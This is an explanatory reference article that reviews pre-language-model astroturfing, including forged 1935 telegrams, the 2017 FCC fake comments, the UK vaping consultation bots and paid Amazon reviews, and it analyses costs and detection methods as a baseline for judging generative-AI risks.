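# Astroturfing and Bot-Driven Comment Manipulation Before Generative Language Models: A Baseline for Judging New Risks

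## What is astroturfing, and what should a baseline measure?

Astroturfing is organised activity disguised as the spontaneous opinion of many independent people. It misleads the audience about who is speaking and how many of them there are, even when the message itself is true. Companies have used it to oppose regulation, governments to counter their critics, and sellers to praise their own goods. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to centrally coordinated campaigns whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting on their own, whether or not they spread falsehoods or use software to post.

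A spammer usually wants a click, while an astroturfer wants to create a false sense that a group agrees, because people more readily believe a message that seems to come from several independent sources (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2010, *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams*).

Some narrower terms name the tools and the organisations:

- A *sock puppet* is an account run by someone who pretends to be a different person. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency, for instance, tweeted as Black Lives Matter activists.
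- A *bot* is an account or submission run by software, which need not involve AI. Ratkiewicz and colleagues recount how nine fake Twitter accounts sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes during a Massachusetts election, about one per account every 80 seconds, a pace that points to a script.
- A *troll farm* is an organisation that pays staff to post through sock puppets. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, cites a Russian reporter who got a job offer in 2022 from one such outfit, Cyber Front Z, which expected 200 comments per shift.
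- A *falsely attributed comment* is one filed in the name of a real person who did not submit it. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) quotes the New York Attorney General on a 2017 comment to the US communications regulator from Kenneth Langsam, who had died seven years earlier.

The categories overlap. One employee can run twenty sock puppets by hand and also schedule their posts with software. Researchers still distinguish human operators from software. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), for example, separates bots from state-sponsored trolls, who are people operating sets of fake accounts. Much early research went into finding bots, although Schoch and colleagues note that bots make up only a small part of recent astroturfing campaigns. Stolen identities are less common on social media than invented ones, but *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) counts them as a threat because whoever takes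 over an identity can also exploit the victim's network.

### A word from the 1970s and a forgery from 1935

The word is a pun on "grassroots". AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass named after the Houston Astrodome, which laid it in 1966. The political sense dates back to at least June 1972, when the writer Sam Smith mocked the newly populist Democratic presidential candidates as "a bunch of salesmen hawking Astroturf". It is usually credited to Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas. In 1985 the insurance lobby spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail to lawmakers to fight proposals to tax employees' fringe benefits and the growing value of life insurance policies. Bentsen remarked that a Texan could "tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf". Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) documents Smith's earlier use and reprints the *Washington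 Post* report of 7 August 1985.

Bentsen complained that somebody had generated the mail, but forged mail dates back at least to 1935. Congress was then debating a bill on utility holding companies, and its so-called death sentence clause would have let regulators abolish many of them. More than 800,000 letters and telegrams against the bill had reached congressional offices by the end of June, according to *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito, 2018). Denis Driscoll, a congressman from Pennsylvania, reported a suspicious number of telegrams from the small town of Warren, many from people whose surnames began with B.

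The Northern Advocate's *Utility Companies* (1935), a wire report in a New Zealand newspaper, carried the local telegraph office manager's testimony to a Senate committee. A utility company's representative had written the messages, attached names from the city directory to 1,300 of them and paid to send them to Washington. Company rules required the office to keep the originals for a year, but a member of staff had ordered them burnt at the representative's suggestion. Time reported that summer that the representative had admitted to hundreds of unauthorised telegrams. The exposure came on 16 July, after the House of Representatives had voted the clause down.

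### Form letters and fraud

*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes three kinds of comments. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation orchestrates large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments. Persuading 50,000 people to sign the same letter is not forgery, even if the result can look much like it to the agency. Falsely attributed comments, which the report calls "malattributed", carry the names of people who did not submit them. Computer-generated comments have content produced by software. A comment can belong to one or more of these categories. For example, someone who asks a program to draft a letter, then reads it and sends it, has filed a computer-generated comment without deceiving anyone.

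Many campaigns fall between open organising and fraud. Mother Jones' *Grassroots or Astroturf?* (1993) describes how seven drug companies hired the firm Powell Tate to counter public support for price controls. The firm lined up "white hats", people and reputable-looking organisations that nobody would connect with the drug makers, to argue the companies' case. It also recruited pro-business citizens for a letter-writing campaign that produced over 50,000 form letters and messages to dozens of members of Congress. If the signatories meant what they signed, no one forged anything. But the companies paid for an appearance of broad support while hiding their role, which fits the definition of astroturfing.

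The distinction matters to people who organise openly. In 2021 Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* included a warning that the Administrative Conference's recommendations, while trying to separate real comments from fake ones, might still disparage mass comments as a disruption. A count of identical letters is therefore a poor measure of fraud. Each case has to be checked for whether the people named agreed to the message and, separately, whether the organiser hid its involvement.

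### Before and after the language models

A generative language model is an AI system that writes new text on request. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Campaigns from before 2019 provide the clearest baseline because they relied on people, templates and simple scripts. Campaigns from the next few years are harder to classify, because capable models existed but OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3. After ChatGPT's release, anyone with a browser could generate fluent text on any subject in seconds.

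An operation's date does not settle whether it used a language model, because some machine-written comments predate ChatGPT. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Henry Farrell, describes an experiment in which researchers used a text generator to submit 1,000 comments to a government body on a question about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Administrators took them for the concerns of real people. The researchers then identified the comments and asked for them to be removed.

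The opposite mistake, crediting AI with what older methods could have done, is probably more common now. In 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 comments against rules that would have phased down gas heaters. A public affairs consultant had contracted with CiviClick, a company that billed itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. The first coverage, which Government Technology carried in February 2026, presented the affair as AI's arrival in astroturfing. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's founder denies using AI in this campaign, though the company does offer clients AI tools for personalising messages. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the letters. Their replies are decent evidence that some comments were falsely attributed,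 but they don't show how the comments were written. Planning Magazine reports that the agency did not definitively conclude that they were AI-generated, and a template and a list of names could have produced the same result in 2015.

Propagandists also do not always adopt a tool because it exists. Musser recalls that analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes once the technology appeared in the 2010s, and that fabricated video stayed a minor part of Russian operations for years afterwards. An office whose budget depends on headcount may have reasons to avoid labour-saving software. Records and operators' mistakes are better evidence that a tool was used. In 2023, for example, observers found networks of Twitter accounts that had tweeted ChatGPT's standard refusal message. Without such a mistake, an admission or a provider's logs, it is safest to describe a recent operation's methods as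 unknown.

### Five parts and a cost formula

The forger in Warren needed the same five things that a modern operator needs. The first was text, which the utility's representative wrote. The second was identities, which were free in the city directory. The third was delivery, which meant paying for telegrams. The fourth was a way to avoid detection. The originals were burned, but this failed because so many of the names came from one part of the alphabet. The fifth was an audience, the members of Congress, who had to believe that they were hearing from voters.

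Online, the identities are accounts, and delivery can be an industry in itself. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) finds that 43 operations posted their tweets through 3,877 different applications. The Massachusetts accounts show how real people in the audience can unknowingly do much of the delivery. The accounts addressed their tweets to users who had already shown interest in the election, and enough of those users passed the link on that Google placed it at the top of the results for the candidate Martha Coakley.

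*Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) instead classifies incidents from 2014 to 2024 by strategy, and finds amplification of a narrative in 42.5% of them and attempts to degrade a target in 30%. This helps explain what operators wanted, but knowing what they had to pay for and where a campaign could fail is more useful for judging a new tool.

The first four parts fit into a simple piece of accounting. The formula is this reference's own device:

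cost per surviving message = (text cost + identity cost + delivery cost) / share that escapes removal

All costs are per message, so an account that costs $2 and posts 100 times has an identity cost of two cents. "Removal" covers a platform deleting a post and an agency discarding a comment, but only if it happens in time. The Warren telegrams therefore count as not removed, because the House voted before the committee exposed them.

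Musser's model is a precedent for this division. It first calculates the cost of a post by a paid writer as the hourly wage divided by the number of posts per hour. Press reports on Russian operations give wages of roughly $1.41 to $9.53 and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44. When a person instead reviews drafts from a language model, Musser adds the cost of the reviewer's time to the model's fee and divides by the share of drafts that are usable, because the operator pays for the unusable ones too. The formula above applies the same reasoning to messages that are posted and then disappear.

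Suppose, for illustration, that text costs $0.44 per message, which is Musser's average, that identity and delivery add $0.56, and that half the messages survive. Each surviving message then costs $2.00. If a model cuts the text cost to one cent and changes nothing else, the figure falls to $1.14, and free text would lower it only to $1.12. If the model instead raises survival from 50% to 80% without changing costs, the figure is $1.25. But if one-cent text leads the operator to post so much that only a quarter survives, the figure rises to $2.28, above the original $2.00. Where accounts are expensive, the cost of text hardly matters. Musser also notes that writing is only one part of an operation and can cost less than maintaining the fake accounts or finding the right channels.

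*Uplift* is the change a generative model makes to these terms, and to the effect on readers, compared with what the same operator could already do without one. Copied text and clumsy translation have often exposed operations, as Musser notes, so better prose may help operators more by delaying detection than by saving money on writers.

The formula leaves out the effect on readers, which is the hardest part to measure, because a cheap message that persuades nobody has achieved little. Carnegie Endowment (2020) says an assessment needs a baseline, a reason to link an action to a particular change, and a way to track that change within an audience. Counts of posts or accounts supply none of these. Reaching readers can also conflict with survival. Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* observes that operators seeking a mass audience want their posts to spread but do not want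 to be caught. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) argues that propagandists who expect removal may give up on building credible personas and settle for distraction, which needs less investment.

### The cases that investigators caught

Almost everything known about these operations comes from ones that were exposed. Schneier and Farrell say investigators detected the fake net neutrality comments of 2017 because they were crude. The fake telegrams from Warren were also crude, with a run of names beginning with B. Wendell Willkie, a utility executive and later a presidential candidate, called the fake telegrams "an infinitesimal percentage" of the protests, and the 1,300 known fakes were indeed under 0.2% of the 800,000 messages. But a forger who had picked names from all over the directory would have left no such clue, and nobody can say how many did.

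Researchers in other fields call this survivorship bias. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of networks that spread malicious software, warns that the networks that faced takedowns may have had features that made them more likely targets. The problem is worse for influence operations because so much of the data comes from one company's removals. Musser's figures for the size of state campaigns cover only activity that someone publicly attributed and Twitter removed, over three years with large gaps. The 2026 study of posting applications still relies on operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021, from an archive that the company no longer offers. Such an archive cannot be used to estimate the share of messages that escapes removal, because it contains only accounts that Twitter suspended.

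Influence operations also receive uneven scrutiny. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Perspectives on Influence Operations Investigations* (2022) finds that the most prominent investigators are Westerners protecting Western publics from a few adversarial states, and that operations elsewhere get much less attention.

Researchers can partly get around this. Schoch and colleagues looked for accounts that posted or shared the same message within a minute of each other, which on average identified 74% of the accounts in the campaigns they tested. They worried that this result might be circular, because Twitter could have used similar methods to find the campaigns, so they included one that Twitter had missed. This was the South Korean secret service's attempt to influence the country's 2012 elections, for which the account names came from agents' laptops. Court files, leaked emails and seized computers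 provide ground truth, meaning independent proof of which accounts or posts were fake. Such proof is scarce, and it also depends on somebody having been caught, but through different mistakes from the ones that platforms look for.

Comparing old operations with new ones does not remove the bias. If language models mainly help operators avoid detection, the operations that benefited most are the least likely to appear in any dataset. Those that do appear will tend to be careless, such as the accounts that tweeted ChatGPT's refusals.

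## How were millions of comments to governments faked?

The 2017 fight over net neutrality provides close to ground truth about a mass forgery because the New York Attorney General's investigators saw company records as well as the comments. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, wanted to repeal rules that stopped providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies extra for faster delivery (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021). Anyone could comment, and the FCC received more than 22 million comments. Attorney General Letitia James reported in May 2021 that about 18 million of them were not genuine.

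| Who filed the fakes | Comments | Position | Names on the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband industry campaign | 8.5 million | Repeal the rules | Real people who had not agreed |
| One college student | 7.7 million | Keep the rules | Invented by software |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Keep the rules | Invented by software |

Only the industry's comments were falsely attributed in the strict sense. HuffPost reports that the student was 19 and that investigators did not publish the student's name. One person with a script and made-up names submitted nearly as many comments as a campaign that cost millions of dollars. The FCC's system accepted both real and made-up names.

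### From a sweepstakes form to the docket

Broadband for America, a group backed by AT&T, Charter, Comcast and other providers, ran the industry campaign. According to an internal planning document reported in Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, apparent grassroots support would give the FCC "cover" for the repeal. The group hired a lobbying firm, which contracted with lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers or campaigns. MediaPost reports that many of the details came from people who had submitted them online to enter a sweepstake or claim a gift card. The lead generators were supposed to find people willing to put their names to a comment, but six of the companies committed fraud instead.

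Fluent supplied about 4.8 million fake comments, more than half of the industry's total. React2Media supplied about 329,000 and Opt-Intelligence more than 250,000, according to the Attorney General's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2021) reposted. Fluent and React2Media had also produced millions of fake comments and messages for dozens of advocacy campaigns besides the one on net neutrality.

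Another supplier used data from outside its own lists. Reporters at BuzzFeed News traced a batch of 1.9 million comments and found that most of the email addresses also appeared in a single data breach. One leaked address proves little, because breaches have exposed a large share of internet users. But genuine commenters' addresses should be scattered across many breaches, so if a batch overlaps heavily with one breach, its addresses probably came from there.

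The Attorney General's investigators later traced the match to an advertising company, BuzzFeed News reported in *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The company had copied the details of about 1.4 million people from records stolen and dumped online in 2016. None of those people had agreed to comment. For about 100,000 more comments, the company reused details it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. These figures total about 1.5 million, less than the 1.9 million in the batch, so the company may not have supplied all of it.

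### What 49 cents bought

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the companies that carried out the campaign, according to NYSSCPA (2021), the New York accountants' society. Dividing by the number of fake comments gives the price of each one:

$4.2 million / 8.5 million comments = $0.49 per comment

Musser's average cost for a post by a paid troll is similar, but it covers only the writer's time, while the 49 cents also covered a name and address, delivery and the suppliers' profit.

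The forgers' own costs were probably well below 49 cents. Recruiting real supporters is expensive because most people who want a gift card will ignore a request to write to a regulator. A lead generator that skips recruiting can keep the money meant for it. It already had names in its files or could copy them for free from a breach. The text cost almost nothing, since even a $1,000 fee for drafting one template would come to less than a tenth of a cent per letter across 1.3 million letters. A free language model would therefore have saved the industry very little on this kind of campaign.

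Removal did not raise the cost per message either. An outside researcher could still download more than 22 million comments at the end of October 2017, two months after the comment period closed, so each surviving message also cost about 49 cents.

The companies that supplied the fake comments faced the penalties. In 2021 Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, React2Media $550,000 and Opt-Intelligence $150,000. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) attributes more than 5.3 million fake comments to the three firms, so the $4.4 million total is a little over 80 cents per comment. That is more than the average price the industry paid, although Fluent and React2Media presumably earned money from their other fake campaigns too. In May 2023 the Attorney General announced settlements worth $615,000 with three more companies, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient.

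The broadband companies paid no penalty. Investigators found that the campaign's organisers had ignored "red flags", but found no evidence that the companies funding the work had "direct knowledge of fraud". They also did not find that the companies had violated New York law, as Law&Crime reports. The suppliers may have deceived their clients, or the clients may have preferred not to ask, and a chain of contractors makes either hard to prove. The campaign would have been astroturfing even if every signature had been genuine, because its sponsorship was hidden, as with the drug companies' form letters.

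### One sentence, 1,440 wordings

Some of the fake comments were identical copies, which are easy to spot. Others came from a mail-merge template, a text with slots that a program fills from lists of synonyms. Here is an invented sentence with six slots:

[I urge / I ask / I call on] the [FCC / Commission] to [repeal / undo / reverse / scrap] the [heavy-handed / burdensome / outdated / needless / harmful] [rules / regulations / restrictions] on [the internet / internet providers / broadband / the web].

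Each choice is independent of the others, so the numbers of options multiply:

3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 wordings

A writer needs only 21 words and phrases to create 1,440 versions of one sentence. Adding a second sentence with the same number of choices raises the total to 1,440 × 1,440, or about 2.07 million different letters. A third raises it to nearly 3 billion, using only 63 words and phrases.

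A forger who fills the slots at random needs far more possible wordings than letters. Suppose a program draws 1.3 million letters from the 2.07 million that two sentences allow. By chance it will pick many wordings more than once, and will end up with only about 970,000 different texts. With three sentences the expected number of identical pairs is roughly

n² / 2N = (1.3 million)² / (2 × 2.99 billion) ≈ 280

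where n is the number of letters drawn and N the number of possible wordings. Three identical copies of the same letter would be very unlikely. The real letters followed a similar pattern: a few wordings occurred twice and none occurred more often.

### How Kao sorted 22 million comments

Jeff Kao found these letters while the repeal was still a draft, in an analysis published by HackerNoon (2017). Kao opposed the repeal and had once been a summer clerk for an FCC commissioner who opposed it too, and disclosed the clerkship. Kao also posted the data and code, so that others could repeat the work. It had four steps:

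1. **Remove the duplicates.** Kao used a hash function, which turns each text into a short fingerprint, and counted the matching fingerprints. This reduced more than 22 million comments to 2,955,182 distinct texts. Changing a single letter changes the fingerprint, so the mail-merged comments passed through this step as if they were all original.
2. **Turn each comment into a vector.** A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that people use in similar contexts have similar numbers. Kao averaged the vectors of all the words in a comment. Swapping one word in a comment of n words shifts this average by only 1/n of the distance between the old word and the new one. Since synonyms lie close together to begin with, a letter with many swapped words still ends up near the original.
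3. **Cluster by meaning.** Software then grouped comments whose vectors were close together. A strict first pass picked out the obvious groups and left about 2 million texts. For looser groups, Kao clustered a sample of 100,000 texts and used the result to assign the rest to a cluster or mark them as outliers. The process found nearly 150 clusters, from dozens of comments to millions, and left fewer than 800,000 texts outside them.
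4. **Sample the remainder.** Kao read 1,000 of these outliers, chosen at random, and found three that clearly supported repeal. That puts support for keeping the rules at 99.7% of the remainder, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.12% to 99.90%.

The largest pro-repeal cluster looked odd because almost every text was unique but the tone and argument hardly varied, whereas the language in other clusters was repetitive. Kao wrote search patterns that matched the interchangeable words and recovered the template behind 1.3 million comments. Five of these comments looked plainly mechanical side by side, but not when they were scattered among 22 million comments, often with very different wordings.

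A cluster of similar comments, like a count of identical letters, is weak evidence of fraud on its own. Making the letters look unrelated is stronger evidence, because an organiser with a million willing signatories has little reason to do so. Even so, the template could not show whether the people named had agreed to the comments. Kao acknowledged that other explanations were possible and suggested checking the comments' timing and email addresses.

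The Attorney General's findings show how much an analysis of text can miss. If all 1.3 million templated comments belonged to the industry campaign, they made up about 15% of its fakes. Kao suspected that the full number ran into the millions, and reporters were already suspicious of two of the next largest pro-repeal letters. But Kao also concluded that no other suspicious campaign, on either side, was as large and as deliberately disguised. The student submitted 7.7 million comments, almost six times as many as the templated ones, and their wording could not reveal that the people named on them did not exist.

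The confidence interval for the 99.7% figure accounts only for sampling error from drawing 1,000 comments from the remainder, not for mistakes in the clustering. The figure describes people who cared enough to write their own comment and leaves out those who honestly signed a form letter, because their comments were not in the remainder.

### Asking the people named

In December 2017, the Wall Street Journal surveyed people whose email addresses were attached to a pro-repeal letter that appeared more than 818,000 times, one of the large blocks Kao had also singled out. The newspaper emailed about 531,000 of the addresses. Of the 2,757 people who replied, 72% said they had not submitted the comment.

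The number of replies is large enough to make chance a minor problem, but only about one person in 200 answered. Someone who discovers a forgery in their own name may be more likely to reply than someone who vaguely remembers clicking a button. Suppose, for illustration, that victims of impersonation were three times as likely to answer. If f is the true share of forged letters, then

3f / (3f + 1 − f) = 0.72

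which gives f = 46%. Even under that unfavourable assumption, this one letter would account for more than 370,000 forgeries. The bias could also run the other way, because a stolen list contains abandoned addresses whose owners will never see the survey. Some people may also have forgotten a letter that they did approve.

The survey is more convincing alongside the Attorney General's evidence than on its own. The newspaper asked the people named on the comments whether they had consented. The investigators traced names back to the suppliers and found copied records where there should have been agreements. Both point to impersonation on a huge scale, and the investigators' evidence does not depend on who answers an email. The evidence is much weaker where officials have only the replies, such as the five that Southern California's air quality agency received.

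### Opposite majorities from the same docket

Kao counted about 8.6 million comments in favour of repeal. Together with the Attorney General's totals, that figure shows how much the apparent result depends on which comments are excluded. The percentages below are approximate, and "all comments" includes a few with no clear position.

| Comments counted | Total | For repeal | Share for repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
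| All comments | 22 million | 8.6 million | 39% |
| All except the student's | 14.3 million | 8.6 million | 60% |
| All except the known fakes | 4.2 million | roughly 0.1 million | roughly 2% |
| Only Kao's remainder | under 0.8 million | about 2,400 | 0.3% |

The raw count favours keeping the rules, but mostly because of one student's fake comments. Filtering out invented names and addresses removes those comments but leaves the industry's fakes, which used real people's details, and the remaining comments show a comfortable majority for repeal. Filtering out repeated and templated text removes both sets of fakes, along with the comments of everyone who signed an honest form letter, and leaves almost nobody in favour of repeal. Each filter sounds reasonable on its own, and each side could pick the one that suited it.

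The third row comes closest to a count of genuine comments, but it is also the least reliable. It subtracts the investigators' 8.5 million from Kao's 8.6 million, and those numbers were produced by different methods. Rounding alone could double the difference or eliminate it. The subtraction does show that comments from genuine supporters of repeal were a small share of those filed in favor of it. None of the four rows measures public opinion, since people who comment on telecoms regulation are not a random sample of the country.

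### 90,835 tick-box answers on vaping

British officials faced a similar reversal in 2023. From 12 October to 6 December, the government consulted the public on creating a "smokefree generation", which would never be able to buy tobacco legally, and on measures against youth vaping, including possible restrictions on disposable vapes. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses, of which officials identified 90,835 as the work of bots. They removed these and analysed the remaining 27,921.

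The officials could identify the fraudulent entries without judging the writing. The survey was an online form, and the fraudulent entries contained data that did not fit the route a person takes when filling it in by hand. Many were also duplicates, and they arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using the published results and a freedom of information request to the Department of Health and Social Care. As Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) recounts, the department told them that every flagged response consisted only of multiple-choice selections. The bots left all 27 boxes for written comments empty. All but two of the 90,835 responses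 answered just three questions. Over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and the same number listed social media as the way the respondent had heard of the consultation.

News reports nevertheless blamed AI. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, attributed the responses to "artificial intelligence bots", and IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* (2026) used the same label. The Guardian called the episode an attempt to use AI to derail health policy. Maani and Gilmore describe automated responses but do not state what technology produced them. The responses did not require a language model, because a short script could have ticked the same three boxes 90,000 times long before ChatGPT. An AI system may have written such a script, but no published evidence shows this.

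Counting the fake responses would have reversed a large majority. Among valid respondents who answered the question, 79.6% supported restrictions on disposable vapes and 18% opposed them. Maani and Gilmore calculate that if officials had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to be opposed. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 27,000 genuine respondents answered the question, about 4,900 of them opposed restrictions. Adding some 90,800 bot responses gives 95,700 opponents out of 117,800 answers, or 81%.

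Among the 27,000 genuine answers, supporters of restrictions outnumbered opponents by about 16,600. Slightly more than that number of fake answers would have produced an apparent majority against restrictions, but the operator sent over five times as many. A smaller batch, sent slowly from many addresses and with the rest of the form filled in, would have been harder to separate from real responses. The department said it had "unambiguously" identified the fakes it removed, so an unknown number of doubtful ones may have remained.

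Nobody outside government has been able to check the classification. The department refused the researchers' first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It refused a narrower request because it considered the metadata and demographic data exempt from disclosure under the law's national security and law enforcement provisions. It eventually released a summary table and the content of the responses, but withheld the data used to identify them as bots.

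The missing data matter because real people can easily submit identical responses when each consists of only three ticks, so duplication is poor evidence of fraud. For example, a campaign website could have shown social media users a single question, collected their clicks and submitted them through its own server. Its responses would skip most of the form, name social media as their source and arrive from a few IP addresses. The department may well have had the information to rule this out, and automated fraud is the more likely explanation, but outsiders cannot confirm it. The FCC's docket was far messier, but its comments were public, so Kao and the newspapers could investigate it without the regulator's help.

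Maani and Gilmore could not identify the sender or establish whether a company had paid. They think the scale and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, consistent with the tobacco industry's past use of mass submissions. They cite the earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. That comparison supports suspicion about the motive more than suspicion that the responses were faked, since campaign responses can be genuine.

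The consultation form would not have helped much to identify who was behind the responses. It required everyone to declare links to the tobacco industry, and 307 respondents did, but it had no question about links to the vaping industry. Maani and Gilmore recommend explicit questions about conflicts of interest and stronger screening for bots, such as limits on submissions from one IP address and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. But a forger can lie when answering the questions, and the think tank Demos warns that barriers against bots also put off real people.

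## How did the market for fake reviews work?

An online shop, unlike a public consultation, can check whether a reviewer bought the product. Amazon labels reviews from confirmed buyers "Verified Purchase". Sellers got around this check by paying strangers to place real orders, so each review came from a real person's account and was tied to a genuine purchase.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studies this trade from inside the private Facebook groups where sellers recruited. *Marketing Science* published the final version in 2022.

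### From a Facebook post to five stars

Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020, He and colleagues counted about 23 groups on an average day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new review requests a day. These figures overstate the size of the market because many sellers and reviewers belonged to several groups. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

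Sellers posted a picture of a product and promised a refund through PayPal, then settled the details by private message. They wanted reviewers in the United States who had an Amazon account and a history of reviews. Sellers sent search terms and a photo rather than a link, because Amazon's software might have noticed a link. The reviewer then searched for the product like any other shopper.

The reviewer paid full price for the product and later posted a five-star review. Sellers told reviewers to wait about ten days before posting, and preferred long reviews with photos or video. Many reviewers had not used the product or even opened the box. Once the review appeared, the seller refunded the price and usually the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products, the seller added a cash commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15.

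Amazon has at times allowed sellers to give products away in return for reviews, but those reviewers could write what they liked and normally disclosed that the product was free. In the Facebook groups, buyers got a refund only if they left a five-star review, and the review did not mention the refund.

Some sellers worked through agents, and nobody could complain to Amazon when a deal went wrong. In a survey reported in *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), 15 agents said they had come across reviewers who took the seller's refund and then returned the product to Amazon for a second refund. Some agents gave the seller their own PayPal address instead of the reviewer's and kept the refund. A reviewer who never got the refund might return the product or leave a bad review. One reviewer described agents who sent people to buy a competitor's product and then withheld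 the refund so that the buyers would retaliate against the competitor.

### What a five-star review cost

The refund was less expensive than it looks, because Amazon passed most of the reviewer's payment on to the seller. He and colleagues work out the full cost of one review as

production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission) + cash commission

Take a $25 product that costs $15 to make. With sales tax at 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9%, an Amazon commission of 8% and no cash on top, the cost is

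$15 + $25 × (0.0656 + 0.029 + 0.08) = $19.37

An ordinary sale of the same product earns $8 after production and Amazon's commission, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. A better-made product that sells for the same price but costs $20 to make would need 8.1 extra sales. If the product costs about $9.30 to make, one extra sale is enough, and He and colleagues think many cheap imports have similar margins. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that cost little to make relative to their price. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment.

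The review costs $19.37, about 40 times as much as one of the broadband industry's fake comments. Nearly all of that pays for identity and delivery, meaning a real account with a real order. The reviewer writes the text as part of the deal, so a language model would save the reviewer some typing but barely reduce the seller's costs.

The cost also helps explain why the groups dealt in positive reviews. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which draws on the same sample of products, observed sellers buying only positive reviews. A seller who wanted to attack a competitor would have to pay for the competitor's product and get nothing back from Amazon. Any customers put off by the bad review might then buy from a different competitor. The agents who withheld refunds had avoided the expense of an attack by making the reviewer pay for the product.

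### What happened to ratings and sales

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked posts from the groups more or less at random and found the products on Amazon, which gave a sample of about 1,500. Sherry He and colleagues recorded these products' reviews daily and their sales ranks twice a week. They also tracked reviews of 2,714 competing products from the same search results.

The products ranged from humidifiers to bug zappers, and half cost $24 or less. Few were struggling newcomers. Their average rating was 4.4 stars when sellers began recruiting reviewers, compared with 4.2 for competitors, and only 8% had no reviews. Earlier, unobserved campaigns may already have raised some of those ratings. Hardly any products came from well-known brands, although such brands could be using more private channels.

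| Measure | During the campaign | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating in new reviews | Rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars | Fell below its starting level |
| New reviews per week | Nearly doubled | Fell |
| Units sold per week | Rose from about 16 to about 20 | Fell |
| Position in search results | Improved | Kept most of the gain for two months |

The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. The newest products did worst, and more than 20% of their ratings were one-star two months after the campaign. Some economists had defended fake reviews by arguing that a good new product may fail because nobody has reviewed it, so a few bought reviews could work like advertising and help customers find it. If that were the usual case, ratings should have held up once real customers had tried the products. Some customers who left one-star ratings may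 have been angry more about inflated expectations than about a bad product, but the reviews had misled them either way.

The rise in sales is harder to interpret because sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising while they recruited reviewers, and the reviewers' own orders counted as sales. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects.

### The purge of March 2020

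Amazon accidentally provided a better test in mid-March 2020, when it deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual. Sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers got little for their money. Sherry He and colleagues used 74 of these sellers' products as a control group for 1,307 products whose campaigns began at other times.

Amazon ranks products by sales, and a lower number is better. After recruiting began, the rank number of the control products rose by about 22%, while that of the other products fell by about 16%. A product at the sample's median rank of 26,200th would drop to about 32,000th with the first change and climb to about 22,000th with the second.

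The second of those positions is 31% lower than the first. The 2021 version of the paper mistakenly reports a 45.5% reduction, which is how much larger 32,000 is than 22,000. The estimate is also imprecise, as its standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 45%.

Several checks support a causal effect. Prices and advertising changed in similar ways in both groups, and the deletions targeted reviewers rather than products. The difference between the groups disappeared when He and colleagues repeated the analysis with the purge dated four weeks earlier or later. But the control group was small, and its products were older and had lower ratings. The analysis could correct for the differences in age and rating only by matching similar products. The purge also coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns in the United States. The analysis removes shocks that affected every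 product equally in a given week, but shopping habits changed more for some products than for others, as with humidifiers and phone chargers.

Outside the purge, Amazon's deletions were accurate but slow. It eventually removed about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers in the groups, compared with 23% on other products. The deleted reviews were mostly five-star, and on average they were longer and had more photos than the rest, as the sellers had requested. But they stayed up for a median of 53 days and an average of over 100, while the campaigns lasted a median of six days and an average of 23. The seller had usually made the extra sales by the time Amazon acted, so most fake reviews can be counted as surviving when estimating an operation's costs.

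### Inferring fraud from hotel reviews

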